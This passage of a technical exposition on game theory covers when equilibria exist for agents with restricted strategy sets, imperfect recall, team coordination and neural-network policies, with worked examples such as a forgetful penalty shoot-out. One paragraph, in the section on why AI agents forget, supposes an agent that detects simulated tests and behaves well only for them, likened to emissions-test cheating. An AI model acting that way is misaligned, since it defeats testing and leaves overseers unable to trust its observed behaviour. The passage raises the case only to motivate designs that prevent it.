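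The proof counts a strategy as a best response only if it is best from every state, and it would fail if being best from the starting state were enough. In Zinkevich's game with ε = 0 and no restrictions, "always L" and "always R" both lose nothing, but their average sometimes plays L and then R, and the column player can then lose 1. This happens because each strategy includes a bad move in a state it never reaches, and the average reaches both of these states. Under the stricter definition, neither strategy is a best response unless the row player never punishes the bad move. Any equilibrium under the stricter definition is also an equilibrium under the ordinary one.

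Forced exploration is a limitation of this kind. Suppose both players in Zinkevich's game can tell the states apart but must give each action a probability of at least 0.1 in every state. The column player prefers L in the left state and R in the right state, but can play them only 90% of the time. The row player plays D in the left state and U in the right state, also 90% of the time. The column player then loses 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 in either state, and neither player can do better within its limits.

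In Bowling and Veloso's example, robots in a building follow fixed routines along the hallways and choose new actions only when all of them have reached intersections. Their choices at one combination of positions do not constrain their choices at another, so the restricted sets are statewise convex. The number of choices still grows quickly. With 20 intersections and three robots, there are 8,000 combinations of positions, and each robot needs separate action probabilities for every one.

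### Players that cannot influence the next state

Players that must act alike in several states can still have an equilibrium if their actions do not affect which state comes next. The probability of being in each state at each step is then fixed, so a player's payoff is the sum, over all states, of its expected reward there times a fixed weight. This sum is linear in the player's strategy, even if the player uses the same probability in many states, because no term multiplies that probability by itself.

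A small change to Zinkevich's game shows the difference. Let a fair coin, instead of the column player, decide whether the game moves to the left or the right state, and keep the rule that each player must use the same probabilities everywhere. The column player's expected loss per round becomes

½(1 − p)(1 − q) + ½pq,

where p is again the row player's probability of U and q the column player's probability of L. The loss no longer contains q². If both players mix evenly, the column player loses 1/4 per round and neither player can gain by changing, so the game now has an equilibrium.

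Bowling and Veloso give the example of a space probe on a predefined trajectory, where each scientific instrument is a separate agent. The instruments affect each other's rewards, since collecting an atmospheric sample can block the camera's view and two instruments may together draw too much power. But none of them can change where the probe goes next. The example works only if the instruments don't use anything up. If they drained a battery, its charge would be part of the state, so their actions would affect the transitions.

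The two arguments combine when a single player controls the transitions. Once that player has fixed its strategy, the others cannot change the course of the game, so convex sets are enough for them. The controlling player faces an ordinary Markov decision process and needs a statewise convex set. In one of Bowling and Veloso's examples, a railway competes with a trucking company. The state is the track already built, which only the railway can change. The trucking company adapts so quickly that the model can ignore its past decisions, but the model would not fit a trucking company that built depots.

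Zinkevich's game also belongs to this class, because only the column player's choice at the start affects which state comes next. The theorem does not apply because the column player's set is convex but not statewise convex. So convexity is not enough for the controlling player, even when no one else influences the transitions. If the column player could choose separately in each state, an equilibrium would exist even with the row player still limited. The column player would play L in the left state and R in the right state, and lose nothing.

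### Common goals and potential games

A team game, in which all players receive the same reward, has an equilibrium if each player's set of permitted strategies is non-empty and compact, even if the players cannot randomise. The common payoff is continuous, so it has a maximum over all combinations of permitted strategies. At that maximum, no player can gain by switching to another permitted strategy, because a gain for one player would raise the common payoff above its maximum.

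Bowling and Veloso apply this to routers that all try to maximise the traffic the network delivers. Each router sees only its own queue and outgoing links. They require any further limitations to keep the strategy sets convex, but their proof never uses convexity. The theorem therefore also covers routers with deterministic rules.

A team may also have worse equilibria. If two players each receive 2 when both choose Bach, 1 when both choose Stravinsky and nothing when their choices differ, then both choosing Stravinsky is an equilibrium, and learners that adjust one at a time can stop there.

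The argument extends to players with different payoffs if there is a single function that changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes its strategy. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley studied such games in 1996 and called the function a potential. A strategy profile that maximizes the potential over the restricted sets is an equilibrium for the same reason as in a team game, and such a profile exists if the sets are compact and the potential is continuous.

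Suppose three programs each choose between a fast and a slow server to minimize their own delay. On the fast server, the delay in seconds equals the number of programs there. On the slow server, it is twice the number of programs there. The potential is the sum of the delays that the programs would each face on arrival if they joined each server one at a time. Because the programs minimize delay, their equilibrium is where the potential is smallest.

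| Programs on the fast server | Delay on the fast server | Delay on the slow server | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | – | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 0 | – | 6 | 12 |

The lowest total is 5, with two programs on the fast server. If one of them moved, its delay would rise from 2 to 4, and the total would also rise by 2. Now suppose two of the programs can run only on the slow server, which rules out the first two rows. The lowest remaining total is 7, with the third program on the fast server. This arrangement is a restricted equilibrium, even though no program randomises.

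In a stochastic game, the potential must track each player's total payoff over the whole course of play. Having a potential for each separate state is not enough, because a player may act against its immediate interest to reach a state that benefits it and harms the others. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) gives algorithms for learning equilibria in more general potential games, where payoffs need not be sums of rewards.

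### One random draw over whole strategies

The results above do not assume that players can choose randomly among complete strategies before play begins. If they can, an equilibrium exists for every limitation that fits Bowling and Veloso's definition of a restricted set. This follows from Glicksberg's theorem, which does not require the sets of strategies to be convex.

To apply the theorem, we treat each permitted strategy as a single action that the player chooses before the game starts. A mixed strategy is then a probability distribution over the permitted strategies, and these distributions form a convex set even if the permitted strategies do not. The rest of Nash's argument still applies.

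Kakutani's theorem covers only finite-dimensional sets, but the distributions over infinitely many strategies form an infinite-dimensional set. Glicksberg extended the theorem to this case by approximation. He chose finitely many points such that every point of the set lies close to one of them. The weighted averages of these points form a finite-dimensional set, so Kakutani's theorem can be used to find an approximate fixed point among them. As the approximation becomes finer, the approximate fixed points accumulate around a limit, which is a fixed point of the original map.

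In Zinkevich's game, this is the single coin toss that restores the equilibrium. If the column player draws "always L" with probability c and "always R" otherwise, the row player earns

cεp + (1 − c)ε(1 − p)

per round. This rises with p if c is above 1/2 and falls if c is below 1/2, so only a fair coin gives the row player no reason to favour either action.

A draw over infinitely many strategies would be impossible to store, but a draw over a few can often give the same expected payoffs. Suppose a player's strategy is a single number q and all payoffs are polynomials of degree d in q. The draw then affects expected payoffs only through the averages of q, q², …, qᵈ. By Carathéodory's theorem, a draw among at most d + 1 values of q can produce the same averages.

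The agent may have to coordinate its parts as well as remember the result of the draw. If separate programs control its behaviour in different states, they must all use the same result, for example by sharing a random seed. If each program tossed its own coin, the agent would be back to mixing independently. A player that consists of neural networks or chooses among programs can make the same kind of draw, provided that making it does not itself reduce the player's payoff.

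The result must also stay secret. An opponent that remembers earlier rounds would soon notice that the column player always plays L. It could then always play U and earn ε per round instead of ε/2. To prevent this, the column player can toss a new coin at the start of each round and remember the result only until the round ends. Its expected loss is again ε/2 against an opponent that cannot tell the states apart, and the opponent cannot use past rounds to predict the next toss.

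A player that can tell the states apart does not need to remember the toss. It can mix evenly at the start, then play L with probability 1 − ε in the left state and R with probability 1 − ε in the right state. On average, it takes each action in each state exactly as often as a player that uses one coin per round.

The existence proof in *Convex Markov Games* uses these frequencies. Payoffs in these games are concave in the frequencies, so the best frequencies form a convex set. The set of corresponding strategies can therefore be shrunk continuously to a single point, even when it is not convex. This method does not work for a player that must use the same probabilities in every state, because no permitted strategy without memory produces the average of the frequencies of "always L" and "always R".

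### Limits that depend on the other players

Agents that run on the same computers can restrict each other, since processor time that one uses is unavailable to the rest. A player's restricted set then changes with the others' choices. Economists met this problem when they modelled consumers, whose budgets depend on prices that they do not set. Arrow and Debreu (1954), in *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, showed that an equilibrium exists under these conditions:

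- Each player's full strategy set is compact and convex.
- Payoffs are continuous, and each player's payoff is quasi-concave in its own strategy, which means that an average of two strategies is never worse than the worse of the two.
- Whatever the others do, the player's permitted set is non-empty and convex.
- The permitted set varies continuously. Its graph is closed, and if the others' choices approach some limit, every strategy permitted at the limit is itself the limit of strategies permitted along the way.

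Suppose a training program uses a share x of a computing cluster and a testing program uses a share y. The training program's loss is (x − y)², so it does best when the shares are equal. The testing program's payoff is y. If the training program has priority and the testing program may use up to 1 − x, the testing program's set of permitted shares shrinks smoothly as x grows. The only equilibrium is then for each program to use half the cluster.

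A sudden cutoff can destroy the equilibrium. Let the testing program use up to half the cluster if the training program's share, x, is at most 1/4, but nothing if x is greater. When x is at most 1/4, the testing program takes half the cluster, so the training program raises its share to 1/2. This shuts the testing program out, so the training program's best share is 0, and the testing program can take half the cluster again. No pair of shares is stable. The permitted sets are non-empty and convex, their graph is closed, and both payoffs are continuous and concave in the player's own share. Only the second half of the last condition fails, because the testing program may use half the cluster at x = 1/4 but none at any larger x. The designer of a shared budget can avoid this failure by reducing allowances gradually.

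Arrow and Debreu derived their result from a theorem Debreu proved in 1952, since republished as *A social equilibrium existence theorem* (Debreu, 2013). The 1952 theorem is more general because it only requires the best responses to form a contractible set, meaning one that can shrink continuously to a single point within itself. Every convex set is contractible, and so are many non-convex sets, such as a crescent.

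*Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) also uses contractibility. It studies limits that all players share and that are concave in each player's own action. Suppose one program chooses the number of copies of a model, another chooses the memory per copy, and the product must not exceed the memory available. Once one program has chosen, the other faces a simple upper limit. But the set of permitted combinations is not convex, because many small copies or a few large ones may fit when a moderate number of moderately large ones does not. In some games with such limits, the permitted set falls into separate pieces. The proof identifies a contractible part of the permitted set, shows that best responses vary continuously within it, and applies a fixed-point theorem that does not require convexity.

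### Which AI designs meet the conditions

Few of the methods that make learning practical in large games produce statewise convex sets, as Bowling and Veloso acknowledge, because these methods are meant to avoid a separate choice in every state. The table shows what the theorems guarantee if every player uses the listed design and nobody makes a random draw before play.

| Design | Restricted set | Where an equilibrium is certain |
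|---|---|---|
| Minimum probability for every action | Statewise convex | Every discounted game |
| Free choice in some states, fixed behaviour in the rest | Statewise convex | Every discounted game |
| Same action probabilities across a group of states | Convex | Games whose transitions no player affects; team and potential games |
| Shared parameters that set the probabilities in all states | Usually not convex | Team and potential games, if the set is compact |
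| Deterministic actions only | Not convex | Team and potential games |

State abstraction belongs in the third row. If only one player controls the transitions, the others can use abstraction and an equilibrium is still guaranteed, provided that the controlling player's strategy set is statewise convex and rewards are discounted. A designer who has to simplify some agents more than others can therefore let the agent that controls the transitions choose separately in each state.

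Shared parameters can also break ordinary convexity. Suppose an agent plays L with probability t in one state and t² in another, where t is a single parameter between 0 and 1. Setting t to 0 gives the probabilities (0, 0), and setting it to 1 gives (1, 1). No value of t gives their average, (1/2, 1/2), because the first probability is 1/2 only when t = 1/2, and the second is then 1/4.

An agent that reuses stored solutions may or may not have a statewise convex policy set. If it always follows the same routine in a region of states, it has no choice to make there, like the robots in their hallways, so its set can be statewise convex. If it chooses among several routines but must apply its choice to the whole region, its choices in those states are no longer independent.

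### Checking whether a game is concave

Rosen's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in every concave game, so a game may have one even if its restricted sets meet none of the statewise conditions. When ε is above 1/2 in Zinkevich's game, play usually moves to the state opposite to the one the column player chose. The coefficient of q² in the loss is then positive, so the column player's payoff is concave, and both players mixing evenly is an equilibrium.

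With one variable, the payoff is concave if its second derivative is never positive. With several variables, the second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian, and the payoff is concave if this matrix has no positive eigenvalue at any combination of strategies. There are infinitely many combinations to check, and Leon and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard for polynomial payoffs of degree three or more in a player's own strategy.

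Their tests replace the infinite check with a search for an algebraic proof. For example, the identity

1 − x² = (1 − x)² + 2x(1 − x)

proves that 1 − x² is never negative when x is between 0 and 1. The first term on the right is a square, and the second is a positive multiple of x(1 − x), which is non-negative on that interval. Leon and colleagues look for a similar formula, built from sums of squares and the inequalities that define the strategy sets, which proves that no eigenvalue exceeds some number λ. If they find one with λ at or below zero, the game is certainly concave. Each test in the series allows polynomials of higher degree than the last, which gives a tighter bound, and a computer can run it by semidefinite programming, a standard form of convex optimisation.

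They also test for monotonicity, a stronger property that the players' payoffs must satisfy jointly. One of their examples is a zero-sum game with no equilibrium, in which the first player acts at two points with separate probabilities x₁ and x₂ and the second player acts with probability y. The first player's payoff is

10x₁x₂ + 2x₁y + 2x₂y − 6x₁ − 6x₂ − 2y + 1.

The game has no equilibrium because of the term 10x₁x₂, which gives the first player's Hessian the eigenvalues 10 and −10. The payoff therefore curves upwards when x₁ and x₂ rise together. For example, if y is 1/2, the first player expects 0 when both its probabilities are 0 or both are 1, but −2.5 when both are 1/2. The second test in the series returned a bound of about 10 for this game, so it could not certify monotonicity. As in Zinkevich's game, an equilibrium would exist if one coin flip decided both choices.

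Leon and colleagues then searched for the nearest game that passes the test, measuring distance by the largest change in any coefficient of the payoff. The game they found no longer contains x₁x₂ and is at distance 10. Deleting only that term also gives a game at distance 10. Both games have an equilibrium at x₁ = x₂ = 0 and y = 1. But in the original game the first player would receive −1 there and could get 1 by raising both its probabilities to 1. The equilibrium of the nearest certified game can therefore be a poor guide to the original one.

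The tests are practical only for small games. When Leon and colleagues ran them on a laptop, two examples with payoffs of degree four and five took less than a tenth of a second each. An example of degree eight, with three actions per player and 168 terms in its payoff formula, took about 38 seconds. They cite an estimate that problems with polynomials of degree four or six are limited to about a dozen variables. A designer could use the tests on an agent with a few adjustable numbers, but not on a neural network with millions of weights.

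## Agents that forget

Zinkevich's game would have an equilibrium if the column player could toss a coin once and remember the result. Game theorists study forgetting with extensive-form games, which represent play as a branching tree that shows exactly what a player has forgotten. One such game is a simpler counterexample, in which one player moves twice and the other once.

### Information sets and recall

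At each node of the tree, one player or chance picks an action, and each action leads to a different branch. Play starts at the root and ends at a leaf, which determines everyone's payoff. An information set is a group of nodes that a player cannot tell apart when it moves. The same actions must be available at every node in the set, and the player's strategy must be the same at each.

A player who can't tell two nodes apart hasn't necessarily forgotten anything. A goalkeeper who jumps before seeing where the ball goes, for example, never knew which node the game had reached. A player has perfect recall if, for any two nodes in the same information set, it passed through the same earlier information sets of its own and took the same actions there on the way to both. Otherwise it has imperfect recall. *Conditional Recall* (2025) cites a result by Ritzberger that splits perfect recall into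 three independent requirements: the player never forgets what it did, never forgets what it knew, and can always tell past, present and future apart.

An absentminded player violates the last of these, because it can pass through the same information set more than once in a single play of the game. The usual example is a driver on a motorway who cannot remember how many exits have gone by. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a version with three identical exits, in which the driver earns 6 for taking the third exit and nothing otherwise. If the driver continues with probability c at each exit, the expected payoff is 6c²(1 − c). The column player in Zinkevich's game is also absentminded, because it acts twice in each round without knowing which move it is making.

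### Why AI agents forget

Tewolde and colleagues argue that designers often have good reasons to make AI agents forget, and that some agents are built in a way that amounts to forgetting. The simplest reason is that computing resources are limited, so a program that discards unimportant details of the past can use a more detailed model of the present. Some poker programs do this.

Privacy is another reason for agents to forget. Tewolde and colleagues mention a driving assistant that takes over when the human makes a serious error. It has to judge the driver's skill but is not allowed to store information about individuals. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a medical system that looks for blood donors. People may be willing to tell it about their health only if it deletes what it learns about anyone it rejects.

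A team whose members cannot communicate also behaves like a forgetful player. If we treat the team as one agent, that agent knows something when one member moves and has forgotten it when the next one does. The same is true of copies of one model that do not share their observations.

Developers may also want an agent to forget that they have tested it. A test in simulation is informative only if the agent cannot tell the simulation from the real world. Otherwise, it could behave well just for the test. Tewolde and colleagues compare such an agent to the Volkswagen cars whose software detected emissions tests. The agent must also forget whether it has already been through a simulation, which makes it absentminded.

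### The forgetful penalty shoot-out

In 2008 Philipp Wichardt published a game with imperfect recall that has no equilibrium in behavioural strategies, which are strategies that randomise separately at each information set. Tewolde and colleagues turned it into a penalty shoot-out. The shooter chooses left or right before the whistle, then forgets her choice and chooses again just before kicking. If the two choices differ, the shot goes wide. If they match, the ball goes to that side, and she scores unless the goalkeeper jumps the same way. The table shows the shooter's payoffs, and the goalkeeper's are the opposite.

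| | Goalkeeper jumps left | Goalkeeper jumps right |
|---|---|---|
| Shooter chooses left twice | −1 | 3 |
| Shooter chooses right twice | 3 | −1 |
| Shooter's choices differ | −1 | −1 |

Let a and b be the shooter's probabilities of choosing left the first and the second time, and let t be the goalkeeper's probability of jumping left. The probability of a goal is

ab(1 − t) + (1 − a)(1 − b)t,

and the shooter's expected payoff is four times this probability, minus 1.

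The goalkeeper wants to cover the side where a shot on target is more likely. The probability of a shot on target is ab to the left and (1 − a)(1 − b) to the right. The first minus the second is a + b − 1, so he jumps left if a + b is above 1 and right if it is below 1. He is willing to randomise only if a + b is exactly 1.

The shooter's best response is to choose left twice if t is below 1/2 and right twice if t is above 1/2. If t is exactly 1/2, both plans are equally good, and all her other strategies are worse because they sometimes send the ball wide. So a + b is either 2 or 0 whenever the shooter plays a best response. The goalkeeper's best response is then to jump with certainty to the side the shooter chose, which makes the shooter want to switch sides. The game therefore has no equilibrium in behavioural strategies.

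The shooter can choose a and b independently, so her strategy set is a square, which is convex and compact. Her payoff contains the product ab, so it is linear in each probability separately but not concave in both together. Her best responses to a goalkeeper who mixes evenly are two opposite corners of the square. Bowling and Veloso's theorem for statewise convex sets does not apply, because the shooter must use the same probability b in two states, one where she first chose left and one where she first chose right.

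The duality gap of a zero-sum game is the lowest payoff one player can hold the other to, minus the highest payoff the other can guarantee. In the shoot-out, the shooter's guaranteed chance of scoring is the smaller of ab and (1 − a)(1 − b). Their product is a(1 − a) × b(1 − b), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller one is at most 1/4. She reaches 1/4 by mixing evenly both times, which gives her a payoff of 0. The goalkeeper can hold her chance of scoring to 1/2 by mixing evenly, which gives her a payoff of 1. He cannot do better, since she can always aim at the side he is less likely to cover. The duality gap is therefore 1 − 0 = 1. Tewolde and colleagues proved that a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium exactly when its duality gap is zero, whatever kind of strategies the players use.

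Wichardt's original game has a larger penalty for mismatched choices. The forgetful player wins or loses 1 if its two choices agree and loses 5 if they differ. Leon and colleagues applied their monotonicity test to this game, which contains the term 10x₁x₂. Its duality gap is also 1, but here the forgetful player's safest strategy is to make the same choice twice without randomising, which limits its loss to 1. The opponent's safest strategy is to mix evenly, which holds the forgetful player to an average payoff of at most 0.

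### Why the two kinds of randomisation differ

The shoot-out does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Before play, the shooter tosses a coin to choose between going left twice and going right twice, and the goalkeeper mixes evenly. The shooter scores half the time, for a payoff of 1, and neither player can gain by changing strategy.

This solution gives the shooter some memory. Her second choice now always matches her first, so if she can still consult the coin when she kicks, she can work out what she did before the whistle. Tewolde and colleagues exclude mixed strategies for this reason. As in Zinkevich's game, the exclusion is not appropriate for a program that can store the result of the toss.

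Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that a player with perfect recall never needs such a draw. For every mixed strategy, the player has a behavioural strategy that leads to each leaf of the tree with the same probability, whatever the other players do. At each information set, this behavioural strategy gives each action the probability that the mixed strategy assigns to it, given that the player has already taken the actions that lead to that set. A shooter with perfect recall would have separate information sets for her second choice, one after left and one after right, so she could first choose left or right with probability 1/2 each and then always repeat that direction.

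A shooter who forgets her first choice has only one information set for her second, so she must choose left with the same probability whether she first chose left or right. To copy the mixed strategy, she would have to choose left with probability 1 after left and 0 after right. If she uses the average, 1/2, half her shots go wide.

We can also describe a strategy by how likely it is to take all the actions that lead to each leaf. Payoffs are then linear in the player's own strategy, but the set of behavioural strategies may no longer be convex. In the shoot-out, the set includes "left twice" and "right twice" but not their average. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, give this lack of convexity as the reason the minimax theorem does not apply. The earlier description has a convex set but a payoff that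 is not concave, so both descriptions fail to meet one of the conditions for Nash's proof.

Absentmindedness can have the opposite effect. The driver has only two deterministic strategies, always exit and always continue. The driver never takes the third exit under either strategy, so tossing a coin to choose between them earns nothing. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 at each exit earns 8/9 on average. An absentminded player may therefore need to randomise at every decision, while the forgetful shooter needs a single draw. If players can make an initial draw among behavioural strategies, Glicksberg's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in both cases.

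### How hard it is to tell whether an equilibrium exists

Tewolde and colleagues proved that it is hard in general to determine whether a game with forgetful agents has an equilibrium. Answering the question exactly is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, a problem known as the existential theory of the reals. That problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The result holds even for two-player zero-sum games in which one player has perfect recall.

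The approximate version only requires distinguishing games with an equilibrium from games in which, whatever strategies the players use, some player can gain more than a given amount ε by deviating. This problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which means that it is among the hardest problems of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, some easily checked condition holds?" Here x is a set of strategies, y is a possible deviation, and the condition is that the deviation gains nothing. Problems in NP have only the "is there an x" part, so even a machine that solved all of them instantly would probably not be enough to solve this one. The approximate problem is this hard even without absentmindedness.

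The proof combines the shoot-out with a game Γ in which it is hard to compute how much player 1 can guarantee. In the combined game, player 2 first chooses whether to leave with a payoff of 0 or continue. If he continues, a fair coin flip determines whether the two play Γ or the shoot-out. In any equilibrium, player 2 always leaves, because if he continued with positive probability, the players would have to be in equilibrium in the shoot-out, which has none.

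An equilibrium therefore exists only if player 2 is content to leave. In the shoot-out, he can always respond to player 1's strategy in a way that holds her to 0 or less, so his decision depends on Γ. If player 1 can guarantee at least 0 in Γ, player 2 cannot gain by continuing, and the larger game has an equilibrium. Otherwise he will want to continue, and there is no equilibrium. Deciding whether the larger game has an equilibrium therefore also decides whether player 1 can guarantee at least 0 in Γ.

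These results concern the worst case. When the players have only a few information sets with a few actions each, Tewolde and colleagues' algorithm answers the approximate question in polynomial time, even if the game tree is very large. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis, 2026) gives a method for any number of players that either finds a behavioural equilibrium or proves that there is none. The method writes down polynomial conditions that every equilibrium must satisfy, then searches the strategies that meet them for one from which no player can gain by deviating. For almost all games, the search ends after finitely many, though possibly very many, steps.

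### Decisions that are optimised separately

An agent that cannot coordinate its decisions may settle for a multiselves equilibrium, which is weaker than a Nash equilibrium. In a multiselves equilibrium, the choice at each information set is the best one given the player's choices at its other information sets and the other players' strategies. The shooter's two choices are then like the moves of two separate players with the same payoff. Each one's payoff is linear in the probability it chooses, so Nash's theorem guarantees that such an equilibrium exists.

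The shoot-out has three multiselves equilibria. In one, the shooter makes each of her two choices at random, with left and right equally likely, and the goalkeeper does the same with his jump. Her payoff is 0. Changing only one choice wouldn't raise it, because the other would still be random, but choosing left both times would give her 1. In another equilibrium, she chooses left twice and the goalkeeper jumps left, so her payoff is −1. Changing only one choice would send the ball wide, which also gives her −1, but choosing right twice would give her 3. The third equilibrium is the same as the second with left and right swapped.

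An absentminded player passes through the same information set several times, so we also have to specify what it assumes about its other visits when it considers deviating at one. There are two answers, named after causal and evidential decision theory. In a causal equilibrium, the player assumes that it deviates only at the current visit and follows its original strategy at all others. In an evidential equilibrium, it assumes that whatever it does now, it also does at every other visit.

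A driver who always exits earns nothing. On the causal view, continuing now means leaving at the second exit instead of the first, which still earns nothing, so always exiting is a causal equilibrium. On the evidential view, a driver who continues with probability 2/3 now does the same at every exit, which earns 8/9, so always exiting is not an evidential equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is an evidential equilibrium, and every evidential equilibrium is a causal one, but the reverse need not hold.

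Nicolas Lambert, Adrian Marple and Yoav Shoham proved in 2019 that every finite game with imperfect recall has a causal equilibrium. The expected payoff of a single deviation is linear in the deviation's probabilities, even when the player's full payoff is a polynomial of high degree. This linearity let Tewolde and colleagues adapt Nash's 1951 proof, which uses a rule for adjusting the players' strategies. They replaced the gain from switching to a pure strategy with the gain from taking an action once, and showed that the profiles the new rule leaves unchanged are causal equilibria.

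A game may have no evidential equilibrium. In Tewolde and colleagues' absentminded shoot-out, the shooter cannot tell her two choices apart, so she chooses left with the same probability s each time. With the payoffs in the table above, the probability of a goal is s²(1 − t) + (1 − s)²t. The coefficient of s² is 1, so the payoff is strictly convex in s and only s = 0 or s = 1 can be a best response. Whichever side she chooses, the goalkeeper's best response is to jump to that side, and hers is then to switch, as before.

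Tewolde and colleagues also varied λ, the shooter's payoff when she shoots left and the goalkeeper jumps left. They proved that the game has an evidential equilibrium if and only if λ is at least 3. Once λ reaches 3, jumping left no longer helps the goalkeeper, so he jumps right and she shoots left. When λ is −1, as in the table, the players are in a causal equilibrium if both choose left and right with equal probability. The shooter gains nothing by changing one choice, but she would raise her payoff from 0 to 1 by changing both to left.

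Multiselves equilibria can be arbitrarily bad, even for a single agent. Suppose an agent chooses left or right twice and forgets its first choice. It earns 1 for choosing left twice, λ for choosing right twice and nothing for a mismatch. Choosing left twice is a multiselves equilibrium, since changing only one choice would lower the payoff to 0. If λ is 1,000, the agent earns a thousandth of what it could. This equilibrium is also fragile, because the agent should switch its second choice to right if the probability of choosing right the first time is above 1/(λ + 1), which is about one in a thousand here.

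Causal equilibria are easier to find. They are the points where a small change in the probabilities at any information set brings no first-order gain, so an algorithm that improves its strategy in small steps can look for them. Tewolde and colleagues showed that finding one is about as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary one-move game. By contrast, approximating the highest payoff an agent can get is NP-hard even for a single forgetful agent.

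Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested algorithms on 61 decision problems for a single forgetful agent, including problems about privacy and testing in simulation. Gurobi, a commercial solver that looks for the best possible strategy, finished only on tiny problems. Methods that look only for a causal equilibrium could handle much larger ones. The fastest used regret matching, which favours actions in proportion to how much more they would have earned so far. Regret matching was often orders of magnitude faster than gradient descent and found strategies at least as good.

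### Forgetting only one's own actions

The shooter forgets what she did but nothing she learned about the world. Games with this kind of forgetting have A-loss recall, where the A stands for action. Formally, for any two nodes a player cannot tell apart, either the player has the same history at both, or at some earlier information set the player took one action on the way to the first node and a different action on the way to the second.

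Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček (2016), in *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games*, found an exact condition for an equilibrium in two-player games of this kind without absentmindedness. They compare the original game with a new one, formed by splitting each player's information sets just enough to restore perfect recall. The original game has a behavioural equilibrium if and only if the new game has one in which each player behaves the same way in all the sets that came from a single original set.

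In the shoot-out, a shooter with perfect recall has to score half the time at equilibrium, whichever way the goalkeeper jumps. She can only do this by choosing her first direction with equal probability and then always repeating it. Her second choice therefore depends on her first, so the condition fails. If the goalkeeper could never save a shot to the left, the shooter would choose left the first time and never reach the position after right. Her strategy could then prescribe left after either first choice, and the forgetful shooter would have an equilibrium.

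The condition works because a player that forgets only its own actions can infer them if it always follows the same deterministic plan. Restoring its memory therefore gives it no new deterministic way to deviate. For other kinds of forgetting, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, because remembering outside events would make new plans possible.

With A-loss recall, a player's best response can be computed in polynomial time, whereas computing it is NP-hard for imperfect recall in general. But Čermák and colleagues also proved that checking whether an equilibrium exists is NP-hard, even in zero-sum games. Finding one equilibrium of the game with restored memory is not enough to settle this, because the only suitable equilibrium may be an average of several others.

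*Simplifying imperfect recall games* (Gimbert, 2025) shows how to convert any game without absentmindedness into an equivalent game with A-loss recall. Sometimes reordering a player's actions is enough. In other cases the new game can be exponentially larger, so the conversion does not make the hard cases easy to solve.

### Teams as forgetful players

Carminati and colleagues describe how teams correspond to forgetful players in two-sided zero-sum games. A team becomes a single player if a coordinator decides at all its members' information sets, and a forgetful player becomes a team if each of its information sets is assigned to a separate member. Behavioural strategies correspond to members who randomise independently, and mixed strategies to members who share a random draw before play begins.

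Their example shows how valuable the shared draw can be. Chance picks a bit, 0 or 1, and shows it to Alice, who publicly announces 0 or 1. Her teammate Bob and their opponent Carol then each guess the bit. The team wins 1 if Bob is right and Carol is wrong, and otherwise loses 1. If Alice and Bob randomise independently, anything she tells him also helps Carol, and they can guarantee winning at most a quarter of the time, for an expected payoff of −1/2.

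Now suppose Alice and Bob secretly toss a coin beforehand. If it lands heads, Alice announces the true bit, and if it lands tails, she announces the opposite. Bob knows how the coin landed, so he always guesses correctly, but Carol learns nothing from the announcement. The team wins half the time, and its expected payoff rises to 0. This team does not have A-loss recall, because Bob lacks information that Alice learned from chance, rather than information about the team's own actions.

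A team without a shared draw still has an equilibrium if we treat its members as separate players. Carminati and colleagues cite a result by von Stengel and Koller that, against a single opponent, the best such equilibrium for the team gives it exactly the payoff it can guarantee when its members randomise independently. In the shoot-out, this is the equilibrium in which everyone mixes evenly, with a payoff of 0. If the shooters shared a coin, the goalkeeper could hold them to 1 but no lower, so the coin is worth 1 to the team, the same as the duality gap.

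Carminati and colleagues also showed how to compute equilibria for teams that share a draw. They convert the game into an equivalent one with perfect recall, which standard algorithms for zero-sum games can solve. Their method requires every player to know how many moves have been made, which rules out absentmindedness. The size of the converted game depends on a number k that measures how much information teammates do not share. In the more compact of their two representations, the size is at most proportional to the number of nodes in the original tree times (b + 1)ᵏ⁺¹, where b is the largest number of actions at any decision. With two actions per decision, this bound triples each time k increases by one, so the method works best for teams whose members know nearly the same things.

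## Players that are neural networks

The forgetful shooter's game has no equilibrium because she uses the same probability in two situations. A neural network's choices in different situations are linked in many more ways, because each of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can affect what it does in every situation. As a result, the strategies that a network of a given size can represent may not form a convex set. A player's payoff also may not be concave in the weights, even when it is linear in the strategy.

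### Averaging weights and averaging strategies

A simple network for playing rock-paper-scissors has a single weight w, which can take any value from −1 to 1. It plays rock with probability max(0, w), paper with probability max(0, −w) and scissors the rest of the time. The function max(0, x), called ReLU, is a common building block of neural networks.

| Weight w | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
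| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The network can play any of the three actions, but its strategies cover only two sides of the triangle of mixed strategies. No value of w makes it play rock half the time and paper half the time, which is the average of "always rock" and "always paper". Averaging the weights for those two strategies, 1 and −1, gives 0, and at w = 0 the network always plays scissors.

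Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the opponent's mixture makes rock and paper earn 1/6 each and scissors lose 1/3. The network's payoff is then |w|/2 − 1/3, which forms a V with its lowest point at w = 0. Every mixture of rock and paper would be a best response for a player who could mix freely, but the network's only best responses are w = 1 and w = −1.

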